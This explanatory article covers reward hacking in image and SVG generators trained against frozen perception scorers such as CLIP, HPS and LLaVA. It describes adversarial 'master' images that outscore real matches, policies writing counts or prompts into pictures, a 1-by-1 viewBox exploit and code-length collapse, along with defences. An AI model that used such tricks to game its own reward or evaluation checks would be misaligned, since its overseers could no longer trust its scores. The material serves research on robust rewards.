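# Exploiting frozen perception models used as reward judges

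## How a frozen perception model becomes a reward

Developers usually train a model that generates images, video or graphics code in two stages. The model first learns to imitate a large collection of examples. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, something rates them, and the training procedure makes highly rated outputs more likely. A training run needs far more ratings than people can affordably supply, so developers mostly use an existing neural network to provide them, such as one that measures how well a picture fits a caption or one that predicts which of two pictures people will prefer.

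The practice is now very common. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counts more than 200 papers since mid-2025 that build on a single training recipe of this kind. The designers of most of these rating networks built them for search, labelling or evaluation, and did not plan for another model to be trained for days to raise the ratings. A model trained this way can produce pictures that rate very well but that people find worse than its earlier ones.

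The *policy* is the model being trained. A *scorer* is a perception network whose output serves as a reward, and it is *frozen* if its weights stay fixed while the policy trains. Its score is a *proxy reward*, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want.

### The training loop

*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the method that most recent work follows. Its policy is Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture over a series of small steps. For each prompt, the policy makes a group of pictures, and a frozen scorer rates each finished picture. The update then raises the probability of the steps that led to above-average pictures and lowers the probability of the others. The slightly changed policy then makes a new group, and the process repeats.

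The generator normally produces the same picture every time from the same starting noise, which leaves little to compare, so Liu and colleagues add randomness at every step. To save computing time, they use only 10 steps per picture in training, compared with 40 in normal use, so the scorer rates rougher pictures than users will see.

The loop is the same when the policy is not the image generator. In *GDB-Reward* (2026), the policy is a language model that writes prompts for a frozen generator. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (Kim, Kim and Ye, 2026) also keeps the generator frozen and trains a correction to its starting noise.

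### The scorers

A large share of the scorers in use descend from CLIP, which *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced. CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, an *embedding*. The training data were 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. For a batch of $N$ pairs, training pulled the $N$ matching embeddings together and pushed the $N^2-N$ mismatched ones apart, with closeness measured as the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

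$$\cos(v,c)=\frac{v\cdot c}{\|v\|\,\|c\|}$$

Here $v$ is the embedding of the image and $c$ that of the text. This number is the *CLIP score*. In *CLIPScore*, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) proposed it for grading captions. In theory it runs from −1 to 1, but they never observed a negative value and generally found values between about 0 and 0.4, so a gap of a few hundredths is already sizeable. CLIP was trained to pick the right caption out of a batch, and a network can do that very well while ignoring a sixth finger.

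*Preference scorers* learn from people's choices between pictures. *Human Preference Score* (2023), or HPS, fine-tuned CLIP on pictures that users had picked from small sets made for the same prompt, and defined its score as 100 times the resulting cosine. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) did the same with 798,090 choices, and *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned a larger CLIP on choices made by users of a web app to produce PickScore. ImageReward builds on BLIP, a different image-text model. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) replaced CLIP with features from Qwen2-VL, a language model that also accepts images.

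Preference scorers typically learn from comparisons between pictures. If two pictures score $r_1$ and $r_2$, the modelled probability that people prefer the first is $1/(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)})$, or some close variant. The data therefore determine a picture's score only relative to other pictures of the kind the annotators saw. Even on those pictures, the scorers err often. PickScore predicted users' choices with 70.5% accuracy, compared with 56.8% for guessing and 68.0% for human experts, who did not know what the user had in mind.

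The LAION aesthetic predictor is a small network on top of CLIP's image features, and it rates a picture without using the prompt. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) traced the ratings it was trained on mostly to English-speaking photographers and western AI enthusiasts, so using it as a reward trains a model towards a particular taste. When they ran it over 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, nothing from the Egyptian, Islamic or Greek and Roman departments reached 6.5, the usual threshold for "high quality".

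Object detectors draw labelled boxes around things in a picture, so they can check whether it contains what the prompt asked for. For counting, Liu and colleagues use the reward $r = 1-|N_{\text{gen}}-N_{\text{ref}}|/N_{\text{ref}}$, where $N_{\text{gen}}$ is the number of objects detected and $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number requested. If the prompt asks for four dogs and the detector finds three, the image gets a reward of 0.75. Grounding DINO and GLIP, two detectors often used in this research, do not build on CLIP.

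When the designer has a reference image that the output should resemble, such as a web page that the policy must reproduce in code, the reward can be the similarity between the two images' features. DINO (unrelated to the detector, despite the name) learns its features from images alone, without captions. LPIPS starts from a pretrained vision network and, according to Wu and colleagues, fits it to people's judgments of how similar two images are. DreamSim does something similar with a mixture of DINO and CLIP-type features, so it is partly descended from CLIP.

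A depth estimator predicts from a single picture how far each pixel lies from the camera. To use it as a reward, the designer compares the depth map it predicts for a generated frame with the depth map of the intended scene. Depth estimators have no text encoder and normally aren't derived from CLIP, but some share an origin with other scorers. Depth Anything, for example, starts from the weights of a later version of DINO.

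Finally, the reward can come from a multimodal language model, which takes an image together with a question. The designer can ask, for example, whether the picture shows a bird above a pair of scissors and use the probability of "yes" as the reward, or ask the model for a grade. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) lists both variants. Neither uses a CLIP score, but many of these models contain an image encoder trained with CLIP's method.

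Designers often combine scorers in a weighted sum,

$$R=\sum_i w_i r_i$$

where $r_i$ is the score from scorer $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. Kim and colleagues, for instance, add up ImageReward, HPSv2, PickScore and the CLIP score. Three of those four are CLIP or a fine-tuned CLIP. *Semantic-First* (2026) gives equal weight to the CLIP score and to a score for emotional tone, and the emotional-tone score also comes from networks that read CLIP features. Even a run that avoids CLIP in its main reward can let it in elsewhere. The structural reward in *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* (2026) uses only GLIP and BLIP, yet CLIP still enters the standard setup through an encoder, a regularising term and the aesthetic predictor. Counting the terms in the sum therefore tends to overstate how many independent opinions it contains.

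The weights can also mislead, because a score's influence depends on its weight times how much the score varies among the pictures being compared. HPS multiplies the cosine by 100, so a difference of 0.01 in cosine is a difference of 1 in HPS. If a reward adds raw HPS to a raw CLIP score with equal weights, HPS will account for nearly all of the difference between totals. To correct for this, *Semantic-First* rescales each score within its group before averaging.

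### What GRPO does with the scores

GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, is the update rule in the Flow-GRPO recipe. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) it first appeared in DeepSeekMath, a project on language models. Its predecessor PPO trains an extra network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without one and compares outputs for the same prompt with each other. For a group of $G$ outputs with rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$, the *advantage* of output $i$ is

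$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Training makes an output more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative, and the change grows with the size of the advantage.

Suppose the policy makes four pictures with CLIP scores of 0.26, 0.28, 0.30 and 0.36. The mean is 0.30 and the standard deviation is 0.037. Suppose also that the fourth picture is poor and the scorer overrated it, and that a sound scorer would have given it 0.27. The last column shows what the advantages would have been with that score.

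| Picture | Score | Advantage | Advantage if picture 4 had scored 0.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | −1.07 | −1.18 |
| 2 | 0.28 | −0.53 | +0.17 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0 | +1.52 |
| 4 | 0.36 | +1.60 | −0.51 |

The judge's one mistaken score dominates the update. The policy moves most strongly towards the bad picture, and picture 3, the best of the four, gets no push.

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) identifies division by the standard deviation as GRPO's distinctive feature. The division limits the effect of outliers, because no advantage can exceed $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 1.73 for a group of four and 3.3 for the groups of twelve in *Semantic-First*. But it also discards the size of the differences between scores. Scores of 0.296, 0.298, 0.300 and 0.306 give exactly the same advantages as the scores in the table, so noise in the third decimal place can produce as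 strong an update as a real difference in quality. A group drops out only when all its scores are equal, since the formula then gives 0/0 and implementations set the advantage to zero.

GRPO also limits how much credit a single update can give for changing an output's probability, which keeps each step small. But small changes in a consistent direction add up over the many steps of a run. Hong and colleagues trained for about 3,000.

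### Scores alone, or the scorer's gradient

GRPO needs only the scorer's scores, but most scorers can also supply a *reward gradient*. A neural network is differentiable, so one can calculate how its score would respond to a small change in each number of its input. The reward gradient is the full set of these responses, and it gives the direction in which changing the picture raises the score fastest. The CLIP version that Hessel and colleagues used takes images of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, so its gradient has 150,528 numbers per picture, compared with one for the score. If the generator is differentiable too, the designer can use the chain rule to calculate how changing the generator's weights would affect the score, and train on that gradient directly, as ReFL and DRaFT do.

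This isn't always possible. The policy in *GDB-Reward* outputs words, and the paper treats the image generator that follows as a black box that passes no gradient. A count of detected dogs has no useful gradient either, because it changes only in whole numbers. In such cases the designer has to train the policy from scores alone.

Score-only training still recovers some gradient information, and Kim and colleagues write down how. Take a starting noise $z$, nudge it in $K$ random directions $\epsilon_i$ by an amount $\sigma$, and score the resulting pictures. Then

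$$g\approx\frac{1}{(K-1)\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(R_i-\bar R)\,\epsilon_i$$

estimates the uphill direction, since each nudge counts in proportion to how far its picture beat the average. What it estimates is the slope of a *smoothed* reward, averaged over a neighbourhood of $z$. A very narrow spike in the score mostly disappears in the averaging, and a kind of picture that never turns up among the samples earns nothing. The exact gradient has neither limitation. It can lead straight to a strange picture that the policy would practically never have produced by chance. Hong and colleagues cite an earlier team's hypothesis that gradient methods are more prone to reward hacking because they have this direct access.

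### How rare errors become common

*Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward while what it is meant to measure stays the same or gets worse. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write $r^\star$ for the true objective and $\tilde r$ for the proxy, and describe hacking as a systematic shift of probability towards outputs that maximise $\tilde r$ while $r^\star$ falls. An *exploit* is a kind of output that earns undeserved reward. In *DiT-Reward* (2026), for example, the score kept rising while faces became front-facing and rigid.

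An *adversarial example* is an input built to make a model give a wrong output. The standard example is a photograph with pixel changes too faint to notice, which a classifier then mislabels. A policy can hack its reward by producing adversarial examples, but it can also exploit a scorer that extends a real pattern in its data. For example, if annotators tended to choose vivid pictures, the scorer may give higher and higher scores as pictures become more lurid.

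One might hope that a scorer with a low error rate would be safe to train on. The difficulty is that error rates describe pictures that somebody collected without regard to their scores, whereas training selects pictures by their scores, errors included. How much difference this makes depends partly on a brake that many recipes apply, the *KL penalty*. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the penalty charges the policy $\pi$ for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training then maximises

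$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[R(x)]-\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

with $\beta$ setting the price. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^\star(x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}$$

The divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi^\star$ equals $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\text{ref}})-\mathbb{E}[R]/\beta$ plus a constant, so maximising the penalised reward is the same as minimising this divergence. Kim and colleagues derive this for starting noise, and the algebra is identical for finished pictures.

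To illustrate the effect of the exponential, suppose one in a thousand of the starting model's pictures is an exploit that scores 0.36, and all the others score 0.30. The ideal policy then produces exploits 0.7% of the time with $\beta=0.03$, 29% with $\beta=0.01$, and over 99% with $\beta=0.005$. The scorer is the same in all three cases, and it is wrong on one in a thousand of the starting model's pictures. In real runs, ordinary pictures differ in score and training only approximates the ideal policy, but lowering $\beta$ still makes exploits more common.

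The penalty limits this growth whether it comes from an exploit or an improvement. Two pictures that were equally rare at the start and score the same get the same boost, however different they look to a person. Liu and colleagues found that a well-chosen penalty let them match the reward of an unpenalised run and keep image quality, but training took longer. *Semantic-First* set the penalty to zero.

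The scorer can also become less reliable during training, which the arithmetic above ignores. As the policy changes, its pictures move away from the ones the scorer learned from, and *HPSv3++* (2026) identifies this drift as a cause of both miscalibrated scores and reward hacking. In the run it reports, the spread of HPSv3's scores shrank from 1.07 to 0.82 as the pictures grew more alike and the scorer got worse at telling good from bad. GRPO divides by that spread, so the updates stay as large as before even as the scores become less reliable.

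## Images built to outscore every genuine match in CLIP

The most direct way to find what earns the highest CLIP score is to search for the image directly, without a policy. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023), Freiberger, Kun and colleagues looked for a single image that would outscore the real pictures for many captions at once. The term "CLIPMasterPrints" comes from fingerprint security, where a master print is a synthetic fingerprint that matches many people's fingers.

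For a set of captions $c_1,\dots,c_n$ and CLIP score $s$, their search solves

$$\max_x\;\min_k\; s(x,c_k)$$

If the search had maximized the average score, it could have settled on an image that fits a few captions very well and the rest badly. Maximizing the minimum forces each step to improve the image's score on whichever caption currently scores lowest. This task is stricter than the one a policy normally faces, since each of a policy's pictures only has to match one prompt.

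### Three ways to search

The simplest search starts from random pixels and takes 1,000 steps along the reward gradient, changing every pixel at each step to raise the lowest score. Projected gradient descent does the same from a real picture, but after each step it clips every colour value to within 15 of the original, on a scale of 0 to 255. The result still looks like the original, with some visible artefacts. Limits of 10 or less gave poor results.

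The black-box search uses only scores, not gradients. A picture of 336 by 336 pixels has 338,688 colour values, too many to search without a gradient, so Freiberger and colleagues searched the latent space of an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures into short codes and decodes them again. Stable Diffusion's decoder needs a code of only 7,056 numbers for a picture of this size. In each round, an evolutionary algorithm called CMA-ES draws about 31 codes from a normal distribution, decodes them and ranks the pictures by their lowest score. It then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the codes that did best. The search ran for 18,000 rounds and scored roughly 560,000 pictures.

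### Ten paintings and one image

The captions were the titles and artists of ten famous paintings, such as the *Mona Lisa* and *Guernica*. All ten were very likely in CLIP's training data, and CLIP distinguished them easily.

| Image | Lowest score on the ten titles | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| The painting that belongs to the title | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| One of the other nine paintings | 0.03 | 0.20 |
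| Random noise | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Gradient search from random pixels | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Black-box search | 0.32 | 0.38 |

The image from the plain gradient search looks like noise to a person, yet CLIP scores it far above each painting for that painting's title. The black-box image is also unrecognisable. It scores higher than nine of the ten paintings and ties with *Las Meninas* at 0.33.

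An image can also score highly without looking ugly. *FoCLIP* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attacked the same ten titles but added penalties for uneven scores across captions and for pixel values outside a set range. The resulting image had an average score of about 0.66 and was still recognisable as a picture of something the titles didn't describe.

The black-box result matters most to a reward designer, although its scores are the lowest of the three, because a policy trained with GRPO also learns from scores alone. Such a policy could therefore find these images even if the scorer's gradient is withheld. The number of attempts is also in line with a training run. A run of 3,000 steps, about as long as the one by Hong and colleagues, would score 600,000 images if it scored 200 at each step.

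Score-only search can also do badly. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) altered pictures so that an image search engine would return them for unrelated queries. On ImageBind, an encoder that extends a CLIP model to sound and other inputs, images from their gradient search came first for 85% of queries on average, compared with 0.7% for their score-only search. The score-only search was limited to 100,000 tries and to images close to a real photograph, and either restriction may explain why it did much worse than the search by Freiberger and colleagues.

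### Why there is room above a genuine match

Even a picture with a fitting caption usually scores only about 0.3, far below the maximum of 1. This is partly because CLIP's image embeddings and text embeddings occupy completely separate regions. Liang, Zhang and colleagues discovered this *modality gap* in *Mind the Gap* (2022). They scaled the embeddings of 5,000 photographs and their captions to length 1 and measured a distance of 0.82 between the centres of the two regions.

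This distance puts a ceiling on genuine matches. For vectors of length 1,

$$\cos(v,c)=1-\tfrac12\|v-c\|^2$$

and the average squared distance within pairs can't be smaller than the squared distance between the two centres. The average score of genuine pairs therefore can't exceed $1-0.82^2/2\approx0.66$. The gap alone doesn't account for scores as low as 0.3. The rest of the shortfall arises because the offset between picture and caption varies from pair to pair.

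The ceiling holds for photographs because of where CLIP places them in the embedding space. The formula does not prevent CLIP from placing a different arrangement of pixels among the captions. Freiberger and colleagues suspected this before they started, and one of their measurements supports it. The image they made by projected gradient descent still looks like its original to a person, but the cosine similarity between the two embeddings is only 0.29.

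CLIP's training does little to close the gap, because it rewards only relative closeness. The training loss divides each cosine by a temperature, which CLIP learned to set at 1/100, and then turns the results into probabilities:

$$p(c_i\mid v)=\frac{e^{\cos(v,c_i)/0.01}}{\sum_j e^{\cos(v,c_j)/0.01}}$$

Suppose the right caption scores 0.30 and 10,000 wrong ones score 0.15 each. Each wrong caption gets $e^{-15}$ times the weight of the right one, so the right caption gets 99.7% of the probability. Raising its score from 0.30 to 0.90 would barely increase that probability. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues, 2026) shows that the loss and its gradient can come arbitrarily close to zero while the modality gap remains, provided each picture's own caption is the nearest one.

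Researchers disagree about where the gap comes from. Liang and colleagues trace it to the random starting weights, which place the two encoders' outputs in different narrow cones before any training. *Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) reports that a gap also emerges when training starts without one. For a designer who uses a frozen CLIP as a scorer, the gap's origin matters less than the empty space the gap leaves.

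Measurements by Zhang and colleagues show how a single image can use that space to outscore thousands of pictures. In ImageBind, captions have an average cosine of 0.219 with each other, and the centre of such a cluster is closer to the captions, on average, than they are to one another. If the captions' average cosine is $\rho$, the centre's average cosine with them is about $\sqrt\rho$, here 0.47. Zhang and colleagues measured 0.454. They then altered a picture to push its embedding towards this centre and reached an average of 0.392 with the captions, compared with 0.311 for genuine pairs. They needed only 100 captions to build such an image, and it ranked first for 21,136 of 25,000 test captions, while the most successful ordinary picture ranked first for 102.

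### Captions and encoders outside the search

Freiberger and colleagues also built images to score highly on 25 class names from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The images from plain and projected gradient descent outscored more than 99% of the real validation photographs of those classes, and the black-box image outscored 98%. On the 975 class names that the search had not used, the black-box image still outscored 74% of the matching photographs on average, and the two gradient-built images outscored 87% and 89%.

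This is probably because many of the names are related in meaning. An image optimized for half of the subtypes of "dog" or "vegetable" scored nearly as well on the other half. Similarly, an exploit that a policy learns on its training prompts would probably also raise its reward on prompts it has never seen.

More recent encoders have the same weakness. Freiberger and colleagues used projected gradient descent to make images that clearly outscored real photographs on BLIP, which ImageReward is built on, and on SigLIP, which trains image and text encoders with a different loss. On a version of CLIP with an older type of image encoder, the images scored only as high as the photographs. These experiments did not test ImageReward itself, which learned a different score on top of BLIP.

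Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, looked for a single faint pattern that would disrupt CLIP-type encoders when added to any picture. Their best pattern cut classification accuracy by 75.6% on average across nine encoders not used to build it. It moves a picture's embedding away from its original position, which causes errors but doesn't raise a score. They also built targeted patterns that move pictures' embeddings towards a chosen caption, which is closer to what a policy would need. However, images made by unconstrained pixel search transfer poorly between models, according to *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026).

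### Countermeasures

If the gap between image and text embeddings makes room for these images, narrowing it should help. Freiberger and colleagues moved all image embeddings a quarter of the way towards the text side and all text embeddings a quarter of the way towards the image side. The images they had already built, which had beaten 98% or more of the real photographs, then beat only 1% to 3%. Algebraically, the shift adds more to a picture's score (before rescaling) the further the picture lies on the image side of the gap. Real photographs all gain about the same, and an image that has crossed towards the captions gains less, which may explain the drop.

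A new search against the shifted model recovered much of the loss, though. The new images beat 63% of photographs with plain gradient search, 45% with projected gradient descent and 39% with black-box search. This supports the view that the gap contributes to the weakness, but half of the original gap remained, so the experiment can't show how much of the weakness would persist with no gap.

Researchers disagree about whether narrowing the gap harms the encoder. Chowers and colleagues find that it makes CLIP's answers more stable under random noise in the embeddings without reducing accuracy, but random noise is a much weaker test than a search. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) cites two earlier attempts in which narrowing the gap after training could reduce performance, and *One Geometry, Different Outcomes* (2026) concludes that no single consequence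 or remedy holds across tasks.

Another option is to screen images before scoring them. Freiberger and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish images made by projected gradient descent from ordinary ones. It reached 99% accuracy on test images made by the same method as the training images. Chen and colleagues used a simpler signal, the drop in CLIP score when an image is converted to greyscale. The score fell by 63% on average for their built images, compared with 8.5% for the originals, and a rule based on this drop reached 91% accuracy. They argue that evading the rule would be difficult, but they did not test it against an attack.

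Blurring any patch of the images made for the paintings lowered their scores by 0.1 to 0.2, but blurring or cropping pictures before scoring may not be enough of a defence. Zhang and colleagues tested one that used compression, blur, colour changes and similar edits. When they included the same edits in the search, the resulting images still ranked first for 24.6% of captions.

Freiberger and colleagues also retrained CLIP. They added a special label for pictures that aren't real photographs, and at every training step they showed the model a noise image and a fooling image that the evolutionary search kept updating. After retraining, the original fooling image scored well below real photographs, but a new search from scratch against the retrained model found an image that scored about as well as the photographs. This second search is the relevant test for a reward because a policy keeps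 searching for as long as training lasts.

### From one free image to a trained policy

These experiments show which images CLIP scores highest when the search is almost unconstrained. A policy is more constrained because it starts as a pretrained generator and must learn to produce the exploit from a prompt. If it is trained only on the score, it must first generate something like the exploit by chance before training can reinforce it.

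Under KL-penalised training with $\beta=0.01$, the odds of an image that scores 0.54 over one that scores 0.30 grow by a factor of $e^{24}$, or about 26 billion. But a good image generator probably produces this particular kind of noise far less than once in 26 billion pictures. The black-box image scores about 0.05 more than a typical painting, which raises its odds by a factor of only about 150. So the CLIPMasterPrints scores don't predict that a policy will end up producing such images.

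Searches that keep a pretrained generator frozen and vary only its starting noise can't produce arbitrary pixels, but they can still exploit the scoring model. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025) describes "verifier hacking" when a random search keeps the noise whose images score highest under CLIP or DINO. *MIRA* (2025) reports that optimising the noise directly often yields high-contrast, oversaturated or unnatural pictures with high scores. One cause, according to *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (2024), is that the optimised noise can be of a kind that was very rare in the generator's training, so the generator's output for it is unreliable.

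Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, show that the result depends heavily on how the search can change the image. They also maximised CLIP similarity without training a generator, but they built each picture as a sum of layers, with resolutions from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224 pixels, and randomly shifted it and added noise during the search. Searching over pixels directly gave the usual noise-like patterns, whereas this method produced recognisable volcanoes and winter streets. The search could still raise the score by writing the prompt into the picture as text, which they suppressed by giving a negative weight to similarity with the phrase "Optical Character Recognition".

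## Generators that write the answer into the picture

Fort and Whitaker had to stop their search from spelling out the prompt inside the picture. Trained policies have also learned to do this, one by painting letters in pixels and another by using the text command of a drawing language.

### A count of turtles, in writing

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) reported an early case in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 with DDPO, a forerunner of Flow-GRPO that also learns from scores alone. In these runs, two frozen networks produced the score. LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, first described the picture in answer to a question such as "what is happening in this image?" BERTScore recall then measured how well the description covered the prompt, by matching each word of the prompt to the most similar word in the description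 and averaging the similarities.

This reward worked well for prompts that paired one of 45 animals with one of three activities. The pictures matched the prompts much more closely, even for prompts like "a dolphin riding a bike", which the original model had never drawn correctly. Nearly all of them also became cartoon-like, though no one had requested that style. Black and colleagues suggest that LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily, or that pictures of animals doing such things are usually cartoons.

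When prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the policy wrote the number into the picture instead of drawing that many. One picture shows eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas". LLaVA based its count on the writing, so its description matched the prompt and the picture earned a reward despite showing the wrong number of animals.

The bad spelling probably helps explain how the policy learned to write the answer into the picture. Stable Diffusion 1.4 could hardly spell, so if only correct text had earned a reward, training would have had little to reinforce. Lettering that loosely resembled the phrase was evidently enough to earn one.

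BERTScore recall could also be exploited because it doesn't penalise extra content in the description. If LLaVA had correctly described the picture as eight turtles under the words "six turtles", both words of the prompt would still have found a match.

### Why CLIP responds to written words

A *typographic attack* places text in an image to change a model's answer. According to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), Goh and colleagues showed in 2021 that sticking a handwritten label on an object makes CLIP classify the object as whatever is written on it. LLaVA has the same weakness, probably because it uses CLIP's image encoder.

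The likely cause is the training data. On the internet, the caption of a poster or a book cover often repeats the words on it, so reading those words is an easy way to pick the right caption. The training loss also treats a photograph of a dog and a picture of the word "dog" the same, as long as both captions mention a dog. *Dyslexify* (2025) also blames CLIP's reliance on text as its training signal. *Less is More* (2023) tested the idea by training CLIP on data with the text regions filtered out or blurred, and reports that this made it more robust on a test set of ImageNet pictures, each with the name of an easily confused category written on it.

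According to *Not What You Asked For*, earlier work traced the effect to a few specialised attention heads in the later layers of CLIP's image encoder. These heads carry information from the patches that contain text into the summary that CLIP compares with the caption. In tests of 99 vision-language models on the SCAM benchmark, written words reduced accuracy by 26% on average.

*Dyslexify* and *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) both suppress, during inference, the parts of the network responsible for the mistake. A simpler fix is to change the text given to the model. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) found that CLIP largely avoids the mistake if the candidate captions mention the writing, as in "an image of a stingray with the word 'tape player' written on it". LLaVA also does better with more informative prompts.

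A reward designer could adopt any of these, but resisting ready-made attack images is easier than holding up through a training run. The CLIP that Freiberger and colleagues retrained also looked repaired until they ran a new search against it. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023) suggests that a repair can leave lettering in the pictures. It used CLIP to steer an image generator, and the pictures often contained prompt words such as "peas" and "corn". Adding a learned prefix to the prompt removed those words, but nonsense strings appeared in their place.

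### A correct measurement of the wrong thing

Black and colleagues also rewarded the policy for pictures that compress badly. The reward was the size of the JPEG file, with the resolution fixed at 512 by 512 pixels. They chose file size because captions rarely mention it, so a user can't get it by prompting. The policy first added sharp edges and fine noise to its animals, and eventually produced only noise.

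As with the turtles, the reward rose while the pictures became useless, but here the scorer's measurement was correct, because noise is very hard to compress. A flawless counter would count eight turtles and give no credit for the writing. But a flawless measurement of file size would give the same rewards as before, and the run would end in noise again. Better perception models can therefore help with the first problem, but to fix the second, the designer has to reward something else.

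Black and colleagues had no general remedy for either. They looked through each model's saved versions and picked the last one from before the model began to deteriorate. They also cite earlier findings that a KL penalty may work no better than stopping early. In another experiment, with ImageReward as the reward, training on the prompt "four wolves in the park" began to go wrong within 25,000 scored pictures (about 100 rounds of 256), judging by a fall in the LAION aesthetic score.

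### A reward for drawing code

In *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained policies that write SVG code. SVG is a text format that describes a picture as a list of shapes with coordinates and colours, and a program called a renderer turns it into pixels. In the main task, the policy receives an image and must write SVG that reproduces it. In a second task, it receives only a text prompt.

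The policy outputs text, so training relies on scores alone. In the main task, each training step used 32 images with 64 attempts at each, or about a million scored drawings over 500 steps.

The reward is a weighted sum of several terms. One compares pixels:

$$R_{\text{img}}=\text{clip}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\left\|I_{\text{in}}-I_{\text{pred}}\right\|^2,\;-1,\;1\right)$$

Here $I_{\text{in}}$ is the original image and $I_{\text{pred}}$ the rendered drawing, both rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, and $N$ is the number of pixel values. The average squared error then equals $2-2\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two images, so the reward is $2\rho-1$, with a minimum of −1. A perfect copy gets 1, a correlation of 0.5 gets 0, and an unrelated drawing gets −1. Making the whole drawing lighter or darker doesn't change the reward. A variant applies the same formula to the edges in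 the two images.

Another term compares the two images with DreamSim. The published conversion is $1-2\times sim$, which makes sense only if $sim$ is a distance that is small for similar images. When the policy works from a text prompt, there is no original image, so the designers can use the CLIP score instead. They also asked a vision-language model a yes-or-no question about whether the drawing resembles the description.

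The last term rewards short code. If $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the length of the policy's code and $L_{\text{gt}}$ the length of the reference code, then

$$R_{\text{len}}=1-\left(\frac{\max(0,\;L_{\text{pred}}-L_{\text{gt}}/2)}{L_{\text{gt}}}\right)^2$$

again cut off at −1.

| Length relative to the reference | Length reward |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 |

Training with such rewards worked well overall. The pixel error of the larger Qwen model, which had already learned to imitate SVG files, fell from 8.60 to 4.01. On average, its code went from about 2,800 tokens longer than the reference to about 250 tokens longer. But Rodriguez and colleagues also saw policies exploit the reward in three ways.

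**The tiny canvas.** An SVG file declares a *viewBox*, the region of the drawing plane that the picture shows. At first, the training code used the viewBox to decide how many pixels to render, then shrank the original image to the same size for comparison. The policy learned to declare a viewBox of 1 by 1. Both images lost nearly all their detail, and the image reward became very high. For example, if a black-and-white original is reduced to a single pixel, subtracting the mean leaves zero in both images, so the error is zero whatever the original showed (provided the code guards against dividing by zero). The flaw was in the rendering step, and the pixel formula was correct for the images it received. Rodriguez and colleagues fixed this by taking the rendering size and proportions from the original image, so the policy no longer controlled them.

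**Ever shorter code.** In some runs, the length term made the code keep getting shorter until the policy collapsed and its output became unusable. Rodriguez and colleagues write that the reward kept increasing as length fell below half the reference, but their published formula gives a constant 1 there. The constant can still lead to collapse. A policy's attempts vary in length, so when their average is half the reference length, the longer attempts lose reward and the shorter ones don't, which keeps pushing the average down. Rodriguez and colleagues tried a fixed reward of −1 below half the reference length. They got more stable training by giving the length term a weight of only 0.1 at first and raising it later.

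Leaving out the length term can cause the opposite problem. *RefineSVG* (2026) adds one because the policy otherwise piles up redundant shapes that make the code longer without improving the picture. In *RULER*, Ran, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a policy on a mixture of the CLIP score, the LAION aesthetic score and HPS. On icons, the code grew from about 300 tokens to 6,300 as the policy covered its drawings with overlapping strokes and repeated ornaments. These additions raised the aesthetic score from 4.4 to 6.2, while an independent rating of quality fell from 0.395 to 0.262.

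SVG has a text element that can print any string, and a policy generating SVGs from text prompts learned to print the prompt on the picture. This raised the CLIP score for the same reason that a label on an object misleads CLIP. Rodriguez and colleagues removed text elements before rendering, so that printing the prompt earned no reward. They also added a large vision-language model to the reward, but this may not help much, since such models also respond to writing in images.

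### Fooling the scorer and fooling the code around it

The question of what a flawless scorer would have done also sorts the three SVG exploits.

| Exploit | What it attacked | Would a flawless perception model have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number written above the turtles | LLaVA | Yes |
| Noise that compresses badly | The choice of target | No |
| Tiny canvas | The rendering step | No |
| Ever shorter code | The length formula | No |
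| Printed prompt | CLIP | Yes |

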